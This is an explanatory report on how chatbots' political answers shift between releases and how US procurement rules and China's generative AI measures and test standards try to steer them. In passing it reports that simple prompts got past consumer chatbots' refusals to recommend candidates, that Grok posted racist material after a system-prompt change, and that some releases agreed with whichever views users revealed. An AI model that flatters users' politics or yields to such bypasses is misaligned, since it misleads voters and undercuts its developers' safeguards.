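# Government pressure and political change between chatbot releases

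## How a chatbot's politics can change from one release to the next

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese chatbots include DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Each runs on a large language model, a huge set of numbers (the weights) that a computer has adjusted until they predict text well. When people ask about elections, laws or wars, a chatbot may take a side, lay out several sides or decline to answer. Its response to the same question may be different a few months later, because developers keep replacing and adjusting their products.

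Governments now try to steer those changes. A US order of July 2025 requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and China's 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold the Communist Party's "core socialist values". Here, government pressure means any law, purchasing condition, investigation, public threat or block that a state uses to try to change a chatbot's answers. A release is any version that a developer makes available, including an unannounced update to a running service. A political shift is a measured difference between two releases in the political questions they answer, the positions they take or how evenly they treat opposing sides.

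Such shifts matter because chatbots can move political opinions. In experiments on British policy issues, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems instructed to persuade moved people 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, though the effects faded substantially within months. Chatbots can have some effect even without such instructions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* that people who read ordinary GPT-4o summaries of two historical events expressed slightly more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia's.

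### Where the politics of an answer comes from

Take one question: should governments abolish the death penalty? Suppose that today's release answers yes, gives its reasons and stops. A developer who wanted a two-sided answer, or none, could intervene at four layers. They differ in speed, in visibility and in whether a change travels with the weights when a developer publishes them for anyone to download. (The times are rough.)

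| Layer | Time a change takes | Does it show from outside? | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Months, usually with a new model | Only in the answers, unless the developer publishes the data | Yes |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Only in the answers, unless the developer explains the change | Yes |
| System prompt | Minutes | Sometimes, if the developer publishes the prompt or a user extracts it | No |
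| Output filter | Minutes to days | Sometimes, if a stock message replaces the answer | No |

**Training text.** A model first learns to predict the next word in huge collections of writing. If those collections contain more arguments against executions than for them, the most likely continuation of the question leans towards abolition. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text behind open-source models and found that every collection leaned left. The models' stances correlated strongly with those in the text, in most cases before any further training. A developer could get a two-sided answer at this layer by adding writing that defends capital punishment, or giving it more weight, and training again, but this is slow and imprecise. Removing writing about executions would also be a poor way to produce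 a refusal, because a model that has seen little about them is more likely to answer badly than to decline.

The next stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses; a few thousand pairs can be enough. Then the model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. The people ranking the answers follow written rules as well as their own judgment. If the rules favour answers that give the cases for and against execution, one-sided answers rank lower. If they favour "I don't take positions on this", the chatbot learns to refuse. The chatbot also applies what it has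 learned to questions whose answers nobody ranked, which makes the method efficient but is also one way political shifts can happen by accident.

How much of a model's politics comes from this stage is in dispute. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared versions of seven downloadable models from before and after post-training. They gave the models short accounts of clashes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Because the researchers ran the models themselves, without the companies' services around them, that lean must be in the weights. Qwen was the extreme case, though, and two of the other three Chinese models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral after post-training.

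Ceron and colleagues measured left-right positions on policy, while Bladon and Bent measured sympathy for countries, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Bladon and Bent also concede that a forced choice may fail to reveal a lean that a model already has before post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which covers bias in general rather than politics, supports a mixed answer. Pretraining accounts for much of what it classes as deep bias, but later stages keep adding to the total, which rises from 35.8% after the first post-training stage to 51.5% after the last. For a developer who wants a different answer in the next release, changing post-training is cheaper than changing pretraining. Timoneda points out that developers can repeat post-training for each release with new rankings and new rules, without rebuilding the whole model.

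The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Adding "on contested questions, give the strongest case for each side" could make a chatbot's answer about the death penalty two-sided the same afternoon. Adding "Do not discuss capital punishment" would mostly produce refusals. These edits do not change the model's weights, so someone who has downloaded the model never receives them. The effects can be large and hard to contain. Shu and colleagues cite the racist and antisemitic material that Grok posted after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims.

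An **output filter** is separate software that can block a question before it reaches the model, or replace an answer before it reaches the user. A filter can produce a refusal immediately by detecting the topic of executions and returning a stock apology. Producing a two-sided answer is harder, because the filter would have to substitute a prepared text or request a rewrite. The model behind the filter still generates its one-sided answer, and anyone who runs the downloaded weights will see it.

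The last two layers belong to the product rather than the model, and the two can behave very differently. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the design studio Convovo asked AI models to recommend one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms. It used the API, which lets outside software reach a model without going through the consumer app. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined when asked the same question directly, but simple prompts got past the refusals and drew out largely the same picks.

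Outsiders usually cannot tell which layer is responsible for a change. In July 2025, Grok's answer to what most threatened Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version gave low birth rates as the answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's changes most likely to fine-tuning, a form of post-training, but a new line in the system prompt would explain an overnight change at least as well.

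### Stance, refusal and even-handedness

Calling a new release "more conservative" or "more neutral" can refer to a change in its stance, its refusal rate or its even-handedness. Stance is the position an answer takes, such as abolishing the death penalty, keeping it, or something in between. The refusal rate is the share of questions that get no substantive answer. Even-handedness is how similarly a chatbot treats matched requests from opposing sides, such as requests for a speech against the death penalty and a speech for it. If the speech against is fluent and the speech for is short, hedged and accompanied by a warning, the treatment is uneven, even if the chatbot never gives an opinion of its own. A chatbot could also openly favour abolition and still write both speeches equally well.

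Averages mix these up. On a scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot that always declines (with refusals scored at the midpoint), one that always gives a balanced view, and one that agrees with whoever is asking can all average 5. Timoneda found a real case. He held the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July, and in each the simulated user first revealed liberal or conservative views. With 0 for "illegal in all cases", 10 for "legal in all cases" and refusals counted as 5, the two releases averaged 5.10 and 4.72, which looks like very little. Among the answers that took a position, however, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users, while Grok 4.3 stayed between 3.9 and 4.7 with them. Conservative users got agreement from both. (The February conversations come from an archive that was not part of the preregistered study, and a single AI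 judge scored both sets, so the direction is safer than the decimals.)

Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. Timoneda includes answers that describe both sides and endorse neither, while the definition above treats them as substantive answers. So if a new release responds to a question about the death penalty with a balanced essay instead of "yes, abolish it", one study will record a jump in refusals and another a move to the centre. The test format also distorts the results. Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes with fixed options and found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked one, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, even after repeated nudges. Refusing to pick an option doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model would decline to discuss the topic.

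### New models and silent updates

A new model has its own name, launch date and weights, so anyone comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, knows what they are comparing and when the switch came. Developers can also update a chatbot silently, under the same name, by editing the system prompt, adding a filter, changing the sources it searches or even replacing the weights. Researchers will notice such a change only if they happened to ask the same questions before and after it.

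Even when researchers detect a change in a chatbot's answers, they may not know what caused it. A team at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked ChatGPT election questions through the accounts of ordinary users, just before the 2026 midterms and again about a week after. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 voting-advice answers before the vote and in 34 of 616 afterwards. Citations of Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built in for the election, fell from 78% of such answers to none. OpenAI could have updated ChatGPT without announcing it, or ChatGPT could have been following an unchanged rule that applies only to upcoming votes. The researchers had also moved their questions into the past tense ("who should I have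 voted for?"), which might by itself explain the new recommendations.

Two users can also get different answers from the same release. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that, in the earlier round, answers that drew on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A comparison of releases still has to control for this effect, along with the ordinary variation between runs.

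Testing through the API solves part of the problem, because some developers offer dated versions there that should not change. But these tests can miss the effects of the app's system prompt and filters. Anthropic raised this objection when a nonprofit found errors in Claude's election answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), although the testers said the web version had given comparable results. Old releases also become unavailable. Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, and Timoneda could make his comparison only because he had kept the February conversations.

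### What a claim of government influence needs

Someone who says that a government changed a chatbot's politics is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A state made a demand, and it is possible to say what the demand was and when it came.
2. The developer had reason to heed it, for instance because it sells to public agencies, needs approval before a launch or fears an investigation.
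3. The developer altered something at one of the four layers.
4. Measurements show a difference between the releases before and after, in the direction of the demand.

Most well-known cases lack at least one of these. When Grok changed overnight in July 2025, there was an alteration and a visibly different answer, but the demand on record came from the company's owner, not from a state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared about two months after the US order and refused more quiz questions than its predecessor. Brookings infers that Anthropic may have added safeguards, but the comparison doesn't show what Anthropic altered or whether the order was the reason. For the other mainstream chatbots, the measured difference was missing, as Brookings found no meaningful move to the right in response to the new politics in Washington. Brookings used two quizzes, which are a crude measure, and ran the tests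 within months of the order, so it could have missed smaller or later shifts.

The order of events can also mislead, because a developer that expects a demand may act before any rule binds it (anticipatory compliance). Comparing releases from before and after the rule's date would then show no change. Even all four links together don't prove that government pressure caused a change, since an owner's wishes, customers' complaints or an accident of training could have produced the same result. Ruling those out requires comparing the releases with others that faced no such demand.

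## The United States order of July 2025 and the contract terms that followed

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order is an instruction to federal agencies that restricts which large language models they may buy, so it applies to developers only through their government contracts. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but that as a buyer it must not choose models that give up accuracy for ideology. Officials then had to turn the order's two short principles into contract language, and they changed the wording at almost every step.

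### The text of the order

Trump justifies the order by saying that Americans will increasingly learn about the world through AI, and that ideological bias distorts the information they get from it. He singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). In the order, DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent race and sex, and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. He gives three examples without naming any company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

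The first example matches Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users found that its image generator was drawing historical Europeans and Americans as people of other races, and Google suspended its generation of pictures of people. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. By that account, Google intended the variety in general but not the changes to historical figures. The case therefore fits awkwardly with the rule it helped to justify, which forbids only what developers encode intentionally. It also involved pictures, while the order covers models that answer in natural language.

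The rule consists of two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, covers the product in one sentence and the developer's conduct in another. Models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs. Only the sentence on developers has an exception, for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

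Under the first half of that exception, a model may write the best conservative case against a carbon tax if an official asks for it. The second half apparently covers judgments that the developer discloses, because a later passage lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Read literally, this would let a developer instruct its model to favour one side of a dispute, publish the instruction and comply with the second sentence. The developer would still have to argue that the result was a neutral tool under the first sentence. The order does not establish which sentence takes precedence.

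Agencies must require compliance with the principles in every new contract for a language model, and in existing contracts where practicable. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor "decommissioning costs". The order does not define these costs, but they presumably include removing the model and moving the work elsewhere. Trump left the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, which include intelligence and military command systems. The order gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court, including citizens who think an agency has bought a slanted chatbot.

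### The budget office asks for documents

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for agencies' spending, had 120 days to write guidance and took 141. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025 (Vought, 2025). The memo repeated both principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI".

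Vought set no test and no score that a model must reach. Agencies must instead get enough information from the vendor to judge compliance for themselves. At a minimum they must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary email inbox is enough

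Large developers already publish most of the minimum information for other customers, so providing it probably takes them little extra work. An agency that plans a more sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public, can ask for more. The enhanced list covers almost every point at which a developer can alter a political answer, including training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts that govern how the model handles contradictory or disputed information, and the types of output that filters restrict. Agencies can also request the results of the vendor's bias tests, for example on pairs of political prompts, and details of any modification the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The American terms can therefore also help agencies find foreign pressure on a model.

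To give these requests force, Vought told agencies in the memo to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. On a close reading, this makes the supply of documents material, rather than the neutrality of the answers. *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, likewise calls the guidance relatively limited because it bars no particular model.

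Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, including a process for their staff to report violations. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. Models under free open-source licences are also exempt, as is AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Image generators are not fully exempt, since agencies must draw on the guidance "where practicable" when they buy them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

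### The Energy Department defines neutrality by behaviour

On 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline, the Energy Department sent its contracting officers a letter with a complete clause attached (Department of Energy, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2026). Under the clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". Default behaviour is what the system does when the user has not explicitly asked for a particular perspective.

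This differs from a ban on intentional encoding. A model that leans left only because its training text does, without anyone at the company choosing that, would breach the Energy Department's clause but not the order's sentence about developers. The department's version is also easier to check, because an evaluator can measure answers but has to guess at intentions. Its weakness is that it doesn't limit what counts as a "viewpoint". A model that says vaccines don't cause autism disfavours a viewpoint, yet the clause's truth-seeking duty requires that answer. Presumably no contracting officer would object, but the wording leaves that decision to the officer.

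Besides handing over documents, the contractor must run and periodically update bias evaluations, re-verify compliance every year, and give advance notice of changes to training data, safety policies or moderation settings that are likely to affect neutrality. If the department finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must propose and carry out a fix at its own expense. A contractor that doesn't fix the problem in time risks losing payment for the affected work, having particular functions suspended, getting a bad mark in its performance record, and having its contract terminated.

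The clause applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, but it excludes management and operating contracts, the type under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories. The letter says the reason is the complexity of applying the policy to research, and it promises further guidance.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other agencies can order, so its wording may apply to far more purchases than one department's. It released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 and a second on 17 June. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a submission by a trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, contains much of the June wording. GSA issued the final version on 28 September, effective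 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) quote its main terms.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model will process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data |
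| Strength of the duty | "commercial efforts" | "must ensure" | "reasonable efforts" |
| Truth | System "must be truthful" on factual prompts | Model "must be truthful" on factual prompts | Model should "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" |
| Neutrality | "neutral, nonpartisan tool"; no favouring of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | "neutral, nonpartisan tool"; DEI not mentioned | No such duty |
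| Partisan judgments | Contractor must not "intentionally encode" them | Contractor must not "intentionally introduce or embed" them, by a list of methods | No such ban |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor addresses performance issues | Until the vendor addresses performance issues | "at any time" |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Only after written notice; the contracting officer fills in a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

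The March draft was stricter than the order in one respect, because it banned partisan judgments without an exception for those that a user prompts or can readily see. Read literally, it could put a vendor in breach if its model wrote a partisan speech that an official had asked for. GSA also wanted to stop systems from refusing requests based on the vendor's "discretionary policies", and a chatbot's standing rule against recommending candidates might well count as one. The draft would also have given officials side-by-side access to old and new releases, which outside researchers usually lack. Before retiring a model, the vendor would have had to make a reasonable effort to provide this access for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one.

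In June GSA removed the reference to DEI and gave contractors more protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government now had to give specific written notice, explain the basis for its finding and allow a chance to remedy it before charging any decommissioning costs. But the duty became stricter, since "must ensure" does not excuse a contractor that tried and failed. GSA also listed the methods that contractors could not use to introduce partisan judgments: choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts, and the reference documents that some systems look up before answering. That list again covers most of the layers, though it does not name output filters.

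The final clause drops almost all of this, and even shortens "historical accuracy" to "accuracy". But GSA kept the government's right to run automated tests of a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft that the clause does not define, and for any other factors the government chooses. Contractors must still report, within seven days, a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, points out that they must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

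A vendor under this clause has no written duty to be neutral, but the government may test its model for ideological content and suspend it at any time. A vendor that wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to guess what officials would consider ideological and adjust the model in advance. Such anticipatory compliance would be difficult to document because the contract contains no standard to compare the change against.

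The clause is a class deviation, so GSA can use it as policy without first completing a formal rulemaking. The agency has promised a rulemaking with another round of public comment. The order and M-26-04 remain in force, and both require agencies to put the Unbiased AI Principles into their contracts. The GSA clause does not clearly do this by itself, so agencies that order through GSA may have to add their own terms, like the Energy Department's.

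### The Pentagon templates and one slanted answer

The Pentagon published its own terms a day after the GSA clause took effect, and it kept the language that GSA had cut. Months earlier, in a memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and ordered his staff to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates in the guidance of 20 October 2026 from the procurement official John Tenaglia: a form on which the office that needs the model selects the documents to request, standard instructions to bidders on what to submit, and contract language for the final award. Tenaglia called compliance with the order and the OMB memo mandatory, but he allowed each part of the department to adapt the wording to the risk of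 a purchase.

The trade outlet MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond after receiving written notice of a possibly noncompliant output. A contractor might receive such a notice if, for example, an Army office asked its chatbot for a neutral summary of a proposal to raise the federal minimum wage and the chatbot answered that Congress should pass it.

1. The official saves the prompt and the answer and reports them through the process that M-26-04 requires every agency to have.
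2. Contracting staff look at what the official asked. A request for a speech in favour would excuse the answer, because the user would have prompted the judgment. This official asked for a neutral summary.
3. The contracting officer sends a written notice on Monday 2 November 2026. If federal holidays do not count, Veterans Day drops out and the vendor must respond by Tuesday 24 November.
4. The vendor tries to reproduce the answer. It can run the same prompt a hundred times, then ask about a proposal to abolish the minimum wage and compare. Perhaps the chatbot endorses the increase in 3 runs out of 100, perhaps in 90.
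5. The vendor replies. It can dispute the finding, explain the result as a rare error, or propose a correction.

The deadline affects what the vendor is likely to change. Three weeks is plenty of time for a new system prompt or filter, barely enough for post-training, and too little for new training text. The vendor only has to respond by the deadline, not finish the repair, but one that wants to report the problem solved will prefer to change the system prompt or filter.

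If the vendor refuses to act, the department can treat the refusal as a breach of a material term and terminate the contract, and the order lets it charge the vendor decommissioning costs. The same answer would have different consequences under other agencies' clauses. The Energy Department's clause targets systematic bias, so a result of 3 in 100 might not breach it. Under the GSA clause, the official could complain only that the answer lacked objectivity, but the government could suspend the chatbot the same day without proving anything.

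The example also depends on whether the vendor developed the model. A developer can inspect its own training and prompts, but a reseller would spend part of the 15 days waiting for a reply from the developer, which may have no contract with the Pentagon.

### The case for the terms, the objections, and what GSA changed

The administration argues that the government, like any buyer, may specify what it wants, and that a civil service serving people of all parties has good reason to want tools that do not take sides. Trump's order directs OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription and leave vendors room for different approaches. Vought's memo lets agencies avoid requesting model weights and other sensitive technical data. On this view, the terms mostly require companies to be open about choices they already make, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell.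 Hegseth added a military argument that ideological tuning interferes with the truthful answers his department relies on.

Critics object first that the wording is vague. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, called "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective and untestable, and predicted that contracting officers would enforce them inconsistently. It asked for objective criteria or an established evaluation framework. Civil liberties groups worried more about deliberate abuse. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for excluding companies whose content officials dislike. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported a similar concern about the Pentagon's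 guidance, that officials could apply its broad language unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

A separate objection is that no contractor could comply even if the terms were clear. The Coalition argued that no current model can guarantee truthful answers, because invented facts are a known limitation of the technology, so "must be truthful" would make every contractor liable from the first day. A paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cited in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'* (2025), called true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". That is a good argument against an absolute standard but a weaker one against any standard, since one model can still be measurably more even-handed than another. A duty to make reasonable efforts would answer most of the objection.

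The most practically important objection is that many federal contractors have little control over a model's neutrality. They build services on models trained by other companies, and the Coalition wrote that neutrality depends largely on training data and weights that these contractors cannot change. GSA had said they could show compliance by either passing the terms on to the developer or getting its written assurance. The Coalition replied that large developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and do not issue assurances for individual contracts. It asked GSA to hold contractors liable only for problems traceable to their own configuration or conduct.

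Comparing the June draft with the final clause shows which of these complaints the text now reflects:

- **Absolute duties.** The Coalition proposed "commercially reasonable efforts", and GSA adopted "reasonable efforts".
- **Vague neutrality terms.** GSA did not define them, as the Coalition had asked. It deleted them, but it kept "unsolicited ideological content", which is at least as vague.
- **Open-ended costs.** GSA replaced the blank in the June draft with a fixed cap of 25% of the affected order.
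- **Lack of control over the model.** GSA narrowed the terms that contractors must pass on, so that they now reach only subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible, even for a model it does not control, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns.
- **Government discretion.** This grew, because officials may now suspend a model at any time.

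GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and a spokesperson told Will that the revised clause "reflects that engagement". This is fairly good evidence that the comments as a whole influenced the revision, but it doesn't show which comments led to which edits. FedScoop reports that GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable they had been, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly, although the shorter text gave it less opportunity to do so.

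The pressure removed the neutrality requirement from only one text, GSA's. The order, the OMB memo and the Energy Department's clause still contain it, and the Pentagon adopted its templates three weeks after GSA had dropped the requirement.

### Whether the consumer version changes too

Federal employees are a small share of chatbot users. The contract terms matter to everyone else only if a change made for the government carries over into the public version.

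Changes made to meet the government's terms would probably reach other customers too, because developers usually train one set of weights and sell access to it in several forms. A change in training or post-training appears in all of them. The order requires models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that it covers how a company makes the model as well as how it sets up one customer's copy. M-26-04 likewise applies however an agency intends to use the model. Maintaining two models is also expensive. The Coalition complained that one of the June requirements, read literally, would force contractors to keep a separate government variant of each commercial model, at disproportionate cost. A developer might find it cheaper to change the common model. When the OMB memo came out, Crowell & Moring noted that the federal government is the world's largest purchaser of goods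 and services, and that its conditions can affect how companies develop products for everyone.

Other features of the terms make separate government and public versions more likely. A government system prompt or filter costs little and leaves the public product unchanged. The OMB memo lists customisable instructions, added to the developer's own, among the controls an agency may ask about. GSA's March draft proposed testing systems "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could have passed with a neutral government configuration and an unchanged consumer app. Ownership rules also keep some changes out of public products. The March draft gave the government exclusive use of any model a vendor customised specifically for it. Under the final clause, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the government still owns developments created specifically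 for it, while vendors keep their underlying models.

Whether a company changes only its government version or the consumer version too probably depends on whether a prompt can correct the fault. If one added instruction can stop a stray endorsement, the company will fix only the government version. A political lean across hundreds of topics is hard to suppress with a prompt, and correcting it in post-training would also change the consumer version unless the company maintains two models. Someone who tests only the public app could therefore miss a real effect of the order.

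### Enforcement so far

The trade press and law firms that covered the order, the memo and the clauses report no contract that an agency refused or ended because a model failed the Unbiased AI Principles. The best-known exclusion of an American AI company, the Pentagon's March 2026 ban on Anthropic's products, followed a dispute over military uses of its models, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

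The silence is weak evidence, because much of the process is not public. M-26-04 does not require agencies to publish users' reports or notices to vendors, and a company that quietly corrects its chatbot within the cure period would never appear in a list of terminated contracts. An agency could also reject a bidder without announcing that politics played a part. The terms are also recent, with the Energy Department's clause dating from May 2026 and the GSA clause and the Pentagon templates from October. But vendors had known the two principles since July 2025, so they had more than a year to adjust before most of the detailed contract language existed.

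## China's values requirement and the test before launch

Unlike the American purchasing terms, China's rules cover nearly every chatbot offered to the Chinese public. They apply before launch, and a technical standard sets percentage thresholds for them.

### What the 2023 measures require

The main text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven departments, among them the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued it on 10 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party's list has twelve of these: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The measures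 don't explain how an answer could uphold harmony, say. Instead, the same clause lists content that the law forbids:

- incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- anything that endangers national security or interests, or harms the nation's image
- incitement to separatism, or anything that undermines national unity and social stability
- advocacy of terrorism or extremism
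- promotion of ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination
- violence and obscenity
- fake and harmful information

A true answer can harm a nation's image, so accuracy is presumably no defence under the second item.

Article 4 requires companies only to take "effective measures" against discrimination and inaccuracy. The government's harsher April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the final version also dropped a safety review of every model and a threat of fines up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The ban on political content, such as incitement to separatism, remained absolute.

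The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train and use an uncensored model internally and, as the measures are worded, could also sell one abroad. The measures do not mention publishing downloadable model weights, so it is unclear whether that alone counts as offering a service. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users and breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

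Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator before launch. The measures do not define that phrase, but companies have filed general chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot.

After launch, the provider is responsible for the chatbot's answers as the producer of the content. Chinese law requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, report it and correct the model through "optimization training", a form of post-training.

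### How a value becomes a percentage

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, gave companies the more exact requirements they needed to test against. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, produced it with help from companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists DeepSeek among its drafters. GB/T marks a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one, but the introduction states that the standard supports filing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting through either.

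Both versions list 31 risks in five groups, and the developer must write test questions for every risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | The seven kinds of content in Article 4, and anything else the law prohibits | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
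| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine or finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content | 20 |

In the test before launch, a model upholds the twelve values by producing none of eight kinds of content. The test doesn't list the values themselves, and a model gets no credit for praising patriotism.

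Before collecting training text from a website or dataset, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information" (mainly the first four groups of risks), the developer must not collect anything from that source. The developer repeats the check after collection, filters all the data, and then tests what is left. At least 96% must be clean in a manual check of 4,000 or more items, and at least 98% in a software check of a tenth of the data. The 2024 text also banned training on information that China blocks online, but the training-data requirements of the 2025 text no longer include that clause.

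**Keywords.** The standard also requires the developer to keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive terms and update it every week. The list must include 200 terms for each of the eight values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These add up to 2,500, and the developer chooses the other 7,500.

**Question banks.** The remaining tests use three banks of questions, which the developer updates at least monthly.

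| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

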